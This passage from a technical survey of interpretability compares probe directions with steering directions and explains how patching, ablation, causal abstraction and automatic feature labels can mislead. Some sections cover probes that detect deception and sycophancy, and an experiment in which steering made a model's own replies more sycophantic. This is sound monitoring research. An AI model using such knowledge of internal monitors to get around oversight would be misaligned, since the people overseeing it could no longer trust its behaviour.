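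Parts of the design also favour the difference of means. The researchers used it to select the layers, and they scaled each push to cover the distance between the class averages, measured along the push's own direction. A direction at an angle to the line between the averages therefore gets a shorter push. In the example above, the difference-of-means push would be (2, 0), with a length of 2, and the probe's would be (1, −1), with a length of 1.41. At a cosine similarity of 0.30, the probe's push would be only 30% as long as the difference-of-means push. This could explain some of logistic regression's weak effects, but not effects in the wrong direction.

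Most of these results also concern the model's judgement of a transcript rather than its own behaviour. When the model replied to prompts from new deception and high-stakes data, steering barely changed another language model's ratings of the behaviour in its replies. In one case involving sycophancy, a moderate push along the difference of means made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic (an effect of −0.92) but raised the average sycophancy rating of its own replies from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10. The coherence of those replies also fell, to 4.17.

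Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a fairer way to set the doses. They measured how much each push changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compared directions at strengths where this side effect was equal. They also tested a whole family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ_W is the covariance within the classes, Δμ is the difference of means and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for noise, while a very large λ gives roughly the direction of the difference of means. In the x₁ and x₂ example, w(λ) is proportional to (1 + λ, −1). Its direction approaches that of the filter as λ goes to 0, matches the compromise (2, −1) at λ = 1, and approaches (1, 0) as λ grows.

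In all three models the researchers tested, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths, the best region for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best region for probing in 59 of 60 cases. But for sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering used matching texts. The comparison covers directions computed from this formula. Logistic regression can produce a different direction when trained on fewer examples than the activation has entries.

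*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a similar family of directions on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually indicates the type of bird. Its results improved steadily as the direction got closer to the difference of means.

Other results do not fit this trend. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered two models on three tasks and measured how often the output met the goal. One task was knowledge conflict, in which a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

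| Model and task | No steering | Difference of means | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, detoxification | 62.8% | 67.9% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1% | 60.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5% | 42.5% | 44.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, detoxification | 62.5% | 70.8% | 63.5% |

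The probe did better on every Llama task, although its lead on knowledge conflicts was smaller than the variation between runs. On Gemma, the probe added almost nothing on two tasks where the difference of means worked well. The difference of means is therefore a sensible first choice for steering, but a developer can't assume it will beat the probe on a new model and task.

### Using later layers to choose the direction

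If the best push depends on the later layers, a method that takes them into account should have an advantage. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method on facts such as "Tokyo is part of Japan". The researchers used a linear map to approximate how the model gets from the activation for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer to the one for "Japan" at a later layer. Running the map backwards gave a direction for "part of Japan" in the earlier layer.

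They used these directions to identify the correct parent of a new item, and then to change the model's answer. For "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany. The edit succeeded if the model then scored Germany above France. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified 75% of parents and succeeded in 56% of edits. A linear classifier trained on the earlier activations identified 55% and succeeded in 35%, while simple averages of those activations identified 40% and succeeded in 16%. The averages steered worse than the classifier here, but the classifier had an unfair advantage because its training data included some of the test examples. Random changes of the same size as the method's succeeded in only 0.14% of edits.

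Even this method could detect relations that it could not control. The table gives its scores for two of the four models, on examples that all four answered correctly without any edit.

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: parents identified | Llama 3.2 3B: edits that worked | Qwen3 14B: parents identified | Qwen3 14B: edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |
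| People | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |

Control was also more domain-specific than detection. Sakata and colleagues compared separate maps for each domain and level of the hierarchy on Llama 3.1 8B with a single map fitted to all five domains. With the single map, the share of parents identified fell only from 75% to 66%, but the share of successful edits fell from 56% to 36%. Good detection in a new domain is therefore weak evidence that steering will work there.

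How a direction transfers between models also depends on whether it is used for steering or detection. If a map M turns one model's activations into another's, a push δ becomes Mδ, but a probe must be multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. For example, doubling x₁ turns the push (1, 0) into (2, 0) and the probe (1, −1) into (½, −1). Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. The difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine pairs were inconclusive by the study's preset criteria.

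### Input features and output features

The same question applies to each feature of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it, then steer with the feature whose label matches the behavior they want. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which track what is in the input text, from output features, which change what the model writes.

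They score both roles against the same list of 20 tokens, which they get by applying the model's final conversion into token scores directly to the feature's direction. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They then take the highest-ranked token t from the list and calculate

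(1 − rank of t / vocabulary size) × probability of t

The output score is the rise in this quantity over the unedited run.

In two Gemma-2 models, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third mostly had low input scores and high output scores. Few features scored high on both. One feature at layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

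Arad and colleagues improved steering by filtering out features with low output scores. On a standard benchmark, they report gains of two to three times over earlier SAE results. Part of that gain comes from their test set-up, which gave higher scores even without the filter. Within that set-up, the filter raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The higher averages cover only the features that passed the filter, so they do not show that every concept became easier to steer.

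Statistical rankings of features have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues ranked SAE features by how differently they behaved on examples with and without the desired output, and found that adding more of the top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering. They also built 32 sets of 100 features, each combining the top 50 with another 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100. A few could have done so by luck alone, but the result is consistent with rank being only a rough guide to a feature's effect.

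Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the question to the features behind a single probe. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct at one layer while it judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. An SAE splits the probe's score into contributions from its features, approximately

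w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. The researchers ranked all 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They ranked them again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each feature.

The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one. The largest effect came from removing 54 features that were high in both rankings, which changed 27% of the model's answers. Removing 16 such features changed 13%. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was narrower. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing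 the probe-only ones changed 8.5%.

The next table gives averages over five runs, with 16 features removed in every row except the first. The figure for the whole direction comes from a separate set of runs.

| What the researchers removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
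| Features most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The probe's direction therefore did affect the answers, but the probe's weights alone were not enough to find the important features. A feature can line up with the probe but rarely be active, so removing it changes little. Choosing features by their actual contribution takes fᵢ into account and comes close to the effect of the whole direction. The pattern formula makes a similar correction by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the activations.

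Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. Across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment used one model, one layer, one SAE and a task with one-word answers, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for a behaviour such as deception in a long conversation.

### The best layer can differ too

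Many researchers steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using three models that accept text, audio and images. They fitted emotion probes at every layer, then added an emotion's direction at one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to measure the emotion in the text the model wrote.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
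|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Wang and colleagues number the layers from 0, so layer 27 is the last one in Qwen. Adding the direction for joy there raised the measured probability of joy by 0.021, about the same as a random direction (0.019). The rise was 0.152 at layer 18 and 0.549 at four middle layers together. The paper's headline figure of a 26-fold gap compares those four layers with the single last layer. The gap between layer 18 and layer 27 is about sevenfold, and this estimate is imprecise because both 95% intervals include zero.

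Wang and colleagues suggest that the last layer is too late to intervene. In Qwen, the word for the target emotion typically first entered the model's 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23, so the choice of word was largely settled by layer 27, the last layer. This cannot be the full explanation, because a large enough push towards a particular word's output vector will change the next token even at the last layer. The direction for joy probably does not push towards a particular word in this way, and it may need later layers to turn it into suitable words.

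They also propose that steering works best between about half and three-quarters of the way through any model. Three models are weak evidence for such a rule, and in MiniCPM even steering at four layers had no clear effect on joy (0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122). Probe accuracy is still of some use for choosing a layer, since its correlation with the steering effect across layers was between 0.36 and 0.55 in the three models.

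Bajwa and Poesio found a similar mismatch for two of their three behaviours. Their detection layer was 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. For deception, the detection layer was 12, which is within the best steering range of 11 to 15. The best steering layers for high stakes and sycophancy are in the first third of the model, well outside the range that Wang and colleagues propose.

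### When the same direction serves both purposes

The same direction sometimes works for both detection and control. In the simplest case, a filter w of length 1 satisfies Σw = cw for some number c. The variance of its score is then c, so the pattern is cw/c = w, the same as the filter. This holds for every direction if the entries of the activation are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It also holds for any principal component, which is one of the perpendicular directions that principal component analysis finds, starting with the direction of greatest variance.

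Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used principal components to control which language a model writes in, choosing at each layer the component that best separated activations for two languages. Pushing Qwen 3.5-2B from English towards Chinese at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in its output from almost zero to 99.4%, while a push of the same size in a random direction gave 2.7%. Pushing from Chinese towards English lowered the share to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% after a random push. Steering also worked in the other model families tested, with models of roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters.

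A principal component does not depend on cancelling noise, which removes one reason for failure. Later layers still may not use the direction, so Srivastav had to steer the model to show that they did. The choice of layer also mattered. In the same Qwen model, steering from English to Chinese worked mainly in layers 17 to 23 of 24, while steering from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range. Very strong steering at the last layer often produced repetitive text.

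Goel and colleagues showed that refusal is another case where one direction can both detect and control a behavior. But Arditi and colleagues chose their direction by its effect on refusal, so their result does not show that the most accurate detector would have controlled refusal equally well.

### Choosing a direction for each purpose

For detection, the evidence supports choosing the direction and layer by their accuracy on held-out data, including data from another source. Logistic regression is a good default. The difference of means is also worth testing, since it was the better detector of sycophancy and tends to change less when the training examples change.

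For steering, the difference of means is a better starting point than the probe's direction, but developers should choose a direction by its measured effects. They can compare these two and a few intermediate directions at several layers, with strengths set so that each disturbs unrelated text equally. The comparison should measure the behaviour the developer wants to change, because a shift in how the model judges a transcript may not carry over to what it writes. Developers should test SAE features the same way, with a quick check of their effect on the output before relying on their labels. They should then test the chosen direction or feature on prompts not used to choose it.

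Someone who wants to know where a property appears in the activations should look at the pattern instead of the weights.

A system that steers only when a probe detects the target concept may need two directions at two different layers. If the best layer for detection comes after the best layer for steering, as it did for high stakes and sycophancy, the model has already passed the steering layer by the time the probe produces a result. The system must then either run the prompt again or start steering at the next token.

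## When does an intervention give a misleading answer?

A direction that changes a model's behaviour may play no part in how the model normally produces that behaviour. An edit can activate a pathway to the output that the model otherwise never uses, or set activations to values that no prompt produces. Removing a component that matters can also have little effect if later layers compensate for the loss, which makes the component look unimportant.

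### Patching through a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated the first of these errors with a network small enough to work out by hand. The network copies its input x to two activations, d and k, while a third, r, is always 0. The output is 2r + k, which equals x as long as r is 0. Makelov and colleagues call d disconnected because it tracks the input but has no effect on the output, and r dormant because it could affect the output but never varies.

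Suppose we patch from a source run with x = 1 into a base run with x = −1. Written as (d, r), the source is (1, 0) and the base is (−1, 0). Patching d alone gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged. Patching r alone also does nothing, because r is 0 in both runs. But now suppose we patch along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source scores 1/√2 on v and the base scores −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × v, or (1, 1), to the base:

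(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

This sets r to 1, a value it never has on a normal run. Since k is still −1, the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same output that patching k gives. Someone who saw only the output could conclude that the network carries its input along v.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads but seemed to contribute very little. Makelov and colleagues searched this MLP, and the residual stream just after it, with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output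 as intended when patched. They patched between prompts that listed the names in opposite orders and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with a 100% reduction meaning that the model no longer favoured either name.

| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
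| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 entries but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on anything later. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. Replacing the whole activation, which corresponds to moving from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) in the small network, slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

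### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call such results an "interpretability illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the label and regards the results as discoveries about how networks distribute information.

One of their objections concerns the test in the second row of the table. In the small network, both sides agree that k carries the signal. But part of the k direction changes r and k without changing 2r + k. Removing that part leaves the vector (d, r, k) = (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector has only 20% of the original effect. A direction that the network uses therefore seems to fail the test.

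The 20% figure applies only if the shortened vector is not rescaled. Wu and colleagues expect that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, would increase the loss. In this network rescaling removes the loss, because the patch turns (−1, 0, −1) into (−1, 0.8, −0.6), which gives an output of 1. But the misleading direction v also keeps its full effect after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, more than k does. Neither version of the test identifies the right direction, so the objection holds for the small network. It is weaker for GPT-2's MLP, where up to 768 dimensions affect the output instead of one.

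Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they treat as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share such a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the model's preference, as it did here. Another criticism is that a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for any other. That criticism does not apply to the experiment with names, which tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

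The small network can also be described without calling the result an illusion. The directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both track the input, and their effects on the output cancel on every normal run. Patching along v changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept they cannot rule out such cancelling pairs in GPT-2. But they argue that similar directions should exist in almost any MLP between two communicating components, and that it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task. The result with random weights supports their argument, since it cannot depend on anything the MLP learned.

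Stating the claim precisely resolves much of the disagreement. The experiment shows that editing this MLP can shift the answer, but not that GPT-2 normally sends the position of the name through it, and the result for the whole activation is evidence against that. Both groups found a much better direction in the residual stream. Patching it gave the intended answer in 70% of cases in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through it.

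### Activations that no prompt produces

Dormant pathways are one case of a wider problem, which is that edited activations often differ from any that the model produces by itself. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found shifts away from the natural activations with DAS, with SAE reconstructions and with patches that add the difference of class means.

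A shift in activations is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on later layers. It can also be harmless if those layers use only an activation's sign and the edit produces the intended sign. It is harmful when it activates part of the model that is inactive on natural inputs and this affects the conclusion.

Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a network that answers A if any of three units is active and B otherwise. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and is active only if the result is positive, which never happens on natural inputs. Adding the difference of class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the two natural B examples changes both answers to A. In one example, the change comes from the first unit, which also responds to natural A examples. The other example, (0, 0, 1, 0), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third unit. Someone who looked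 only at the answers would not see that the second change depends on a unit that natural inputs never activate.

As a check, they moved the edited activation back to the nearest point between the natural A examples, and the network no longer answered A. They take this to confirm that the effect came from the unnatural activation. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because averages of natural activations can also be unnatural. The point they moved it to, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is halfway between the two natural A examples, yet this network does not classify it as A.

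An edit may also seem safe in the contexts tested but cause problems in others. In an extended version of the network, the third unit pushes the output slightly towards another answer, C. After the edit, a context signal too weak to change the answer on a normal run changes it to C. Ruling this out would require testing every context.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising DAS when its edited activations lie far from the average natural activation with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, a version of the penalty also made the fitted directions work better on classes left out of the fitting. But smaller shifts can still activate hidden pathways, and the study did not resolve how to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

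### Detecting pathways planted on purpose

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests possible detectors on constructed cases with known answers. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

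Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect misleading successes. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 (chance is 0.5) for identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway. Those successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

Liu and Chen did better by looking at later layers. Their method keeps each later neuron within the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's decision disappears. When a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, the AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00. This is close to a best case, since the method looks for out-of-range neurons. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the activations towards natural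 combinations beforehand raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases, but it was still only 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

DAS often found the planted pathways. The table shows the share of its successes that relied mainly on them, for the three kinds of pathway that push neurons out of range.

| Model | Choosing "he" or "she" | Choosing "is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
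| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the pronoun task in GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of DAS's successes that relied on the planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. DAS's success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the researchers also barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal, the penalty no longer worked, and at least 92% of the remaining successes relied on the planted pathways.

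These experiments show that DAS will use a hidden pathway if one is available, but not how often real models have such pathways. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied on out-of-range activity. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B when DAS could not use the strongest directions, where 49 of 154 successes on the verb task relied on such activity. The low figures for standard methods are only partial evidence that hidden pathways are rare, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range.

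### When later layers compensate

The problems so far can make a component look more important than it is. Self-repair, in which backup components take over from an ablated one, can make a component look less important than it is. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in large language models in 2023. The research on names in GPT-2 had also found backup heads that act somewhat like the heads that copy the right name.

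Suppose a model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one, and one attention head contributes 3 of those points. When a researcher ablates that head, a backup that normally contributes nothing adds 2 points, so the lead falls only to 3. The ablation correctly measures the effect of removing the head as 1 point, but this understates the 3 points the head contributed to the original answer.

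Researchers can recover the 3 by ablating the head while holding all later components at their original outputs, which lowers the lead to 1. But this combines activations that may never occur together, which brings back the previous problem. Ablating the head and its backup together also works if the researcher knows which component is the backup. Searching for the backup quickly becomes impractical, since GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

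Tests of single components can also miss a signal that several components share, even without repair. When Wu and colleagues patched the combined attention output of layer 8 in GPT-2, the model gave the intended name in about 48% of cases. Patching any single head in that layer did not have this effect, and patching the two most important heads together produced the intended name in less than 20% of cases.

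### Where a fact can be edited

If an intervention locates a fact in a particular layer, that layer seems the natural place to edit the fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. The method adds noise to the subject's name so that the model can no longer recall the fact, then restores one activation at a time to see which brings back the right answer. Meng and colleagues used the results to decide where to apply ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP.

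Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning in 2023 by comparing where tracing located facts with where edits succeeded. They found that tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit, and that edits worked even in layers where the fact was supposedly not stored. They measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

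Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for why a ROME edit can work in a layer that didn't hold the original fact. ROME changes the MLP's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so an activation h produces the extra output (b·h)a. For the edit to work, b·h must be large for the chosen subject, and a must lead later layers to the new answer. Neither condition requires the layer to have held the original fact.

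Changing activations along a single direction closely reproduced ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL. Removing the direction's disconnected part reduced every rewrite score to below 0.001. This means the dormant pathway is involved here too, but it isn't a fault in the method, because an edit is supposed to change the model. However, a successful edit isn't evidence that the layer stored the fact.

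Tracing and editing test different things, much as the best layer for a probe can differ from the best layer for steering. Restoring an activation may bring a fact back because the information passes through it, while an edit can work anywhere it can override the old answer. A high rewrite score also shows only limited success, since other studies from 2023, which Makelov and colleagues cite, found that editing one fact often fails to change other facts that follow from it.

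### One network, several algorithms

Researchers often want to show that a network implements a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction makes this claim precise. It treats the algorithm as a set of variables that affect one another, and maps the network's states to the algorithm's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the requirement as

τ(network after edit i) = algorithm after edit ω(i)

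where τ translates the states and ω translates the edits. In a stricter version, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own separate part of the network. Without that restriction, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under edits does not show where the network represents each variable.

Suppose a task has four inputs, and the answer is yes if the statements "a₁ = a₂" and "a₃ = a₄" are both true or both false. One algorithm computes the truth value of each statement, stores the results as "left" and "right", and compares them. To test whether a network does this, a researcher takes a base input for which both statements are true and a source input for which the left one is false. Replacing the base's value of "left" with the source's changes the algorithm's answer from yes to no. Patching the source's activations into the part of the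 network that supposedly holds "left" should change the network's answer in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

A second algorithm computes "left", computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies that answer to the output. Each state of this algorithm corresponds to exactly one state of the first, because "right" is true exactly when "left" and the answer match. But changing "left" reverses the answer in the first algorithm, where "right" stays fixed, and does not affect it in the second, where the computed answer stays fixed. If researchers may recode the activations however they like, they can find support for both algorithms.

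*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that explanations need not be unique, because several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour and several algorithms can align with the same network. For example, if either of two pathways in a network is enough for the right answer, a circuit containing either pathway alone reproduces the behaviour.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, causal abstraction with unrestricted maps can perfectly align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task.

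1. Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so an activation identifies its input. Anything the algorithm computes from the input is therefore recoverable from the activation.
2. A one-to-one map can recode each activation so that some entries hold the algorithm's variable and the rest hold everything else about the input.
3. A swap combines the first group of entries from the source with the second group from the base. Many of these combinations match no real input, so the map is free to choose which activation each one stands for.
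4. For every possible output, some activation at that layer produces it. The map can send each combination to an activation that gives the answer the algorithm prescribes.
5. The set of possible inputs is countable (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), so there is room to do this for every combination without conflict.

The theorem also assumes that the network's components can be matched to the algorithm's steps in the right order. The resulting map works like a lookup table, and the algorithm is in the map rather than the network.

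Experiments have produced such maps. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible non-linear maps to align language models with an algorithm for the task with names. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They were tested on examples kept out of the training data, so memorisation does not explain this result. In a small network with random weights, accuracy for the task with four inputs was over 80%. Training does not always find a map. For an algorithm that copies the first input before computing the answer, accuracy stayed near 50%, probably because the maps were not flexible enough.

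### Restricting the map

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The theorem then no longer applies, and the experiments were more informative. In a 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, so their accuracy could distinguish the trained model from one with random weights. But a linear map is the right choice only if the model stores the relevant information linearly, which is not always the case. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, a problem that researchers had already faced with probes.

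Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider a model that represents the subject's gender and number along separate directions but uses only number to choose between "is" and "are". Suppose it represents "man" as (−2, −1) and "woman" as (2, −1), where the first entry is gender and the second is number, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Patching from "woman" into "man" along (1, 1)/√2 adds (2, 2) and gives (0, 1). The model now writes "are", which wrongly suggests that it uses gender to choose the verb.

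This resembles the dormant pathway, but here the second entry varies on normal runs, and 1 is its usual value for a plural, so a check for out-of-range values would find nothing wrong. The researchers report that DAS with linear maps found such "parasite features" in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. Their definition requires the two directions to work independently in the model, and independence is itself hard to define.

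Another reply, recommended in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, is to use generalisation and prediction to work out which maps to allow. There is no reason to expect a map that acts as a lookup table to work on new kinds of input. The test inputs must be new in a way that matters, though, because the maps for random models also did well on unseen examples of the same type.

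### Which problems have a check

| Problem | Most useful check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant pathways | Patch the whole component, and repeat the search with random weights | Real effects that cancel within the component |
| Out-of-range activations | Hold later neurons within their natural ranges | Unnatural combinations of normal values |
| Self-repair | Hold later components fixed, or ablate likely backups together | Backups that nobody thought to include |
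| Choosing where to edit | Try the edit at several layers, and test related facts | Where the model stores the fact |
| Several algorithms that fit | Find inputs or edits on which their predictions differ | Algorithms that agree on every available test |
| Parasite features | No general check yet | |

Someone who only wants to control a model can often accept these gaps if the edit works on new prompts and doesn't change other behaviour. But unnatural combinations, parasite features and algorithms that agree on every test are still unsolved problems for claims about how the model normally works.

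## Does a readable description of an activation explain the behaviour?

Tools that put activations into words can suggest hypotheses about a model, which interventions can then test. Their output often reads like a finished explanation, but it explains the behaviour only if the description is true of the activation and what it describes produced the behaviour. At best, the usual scores for these tools are evidence that the description is true of the activation.

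### Automatic labels for SAE features

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. To score one, a language model receives only the description and some new texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out, the usual score is the share of correct predictions:

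score = (1/M) × Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

Here M is the number of texts, yₘ records whether text m activates the feature, ŷₘ is the prediction, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied the same method to single neurons, testing 100 from each of several networks on 20 new texts per neuron, half of which activated the neuron. The average score was 0.866 in a network where only a few neurons can be active at a time, and 0.605 in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. Guessing would score 0.5.

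This calculation doesn't use the model's output. In the small model with two activations, the label "c is +1" predicts perfectly when h₂ is positive, so it would score 1 even though h₂ has no effect on the answer. Cutting every connection from a feature to the later layers wouldn't change its score. This is why Arad and colleagues needed a separate output score to find features that were useful for steering.

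A high score may also cover only part of a feature's activity. *Sparse Transformer* chose its positive examples in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, which favours the cases the description was written to fit. Labels in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored significantly lower on random text alone than on a mixture of random and top-activating text. SAE features still did better than the alternatives tested, especially in early layers.

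### Good labels for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network test to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. One version used the weights from before training, and others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

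Llama-3.1-70B labelled 100 features from each SAE. To score each label, it predicted whether marked tokens in a text would activate the feature. In the largest model, the AUROCs for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The test separated trained from random networks better in the smaller models, because their random versions scored relatively low.

Random weights leave words distinguishable, as the probe results showed, so an SAE can learn a feature that responds to one word, and a label naming that word will be accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how far features depended on single words with the entropy

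−Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random versions it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

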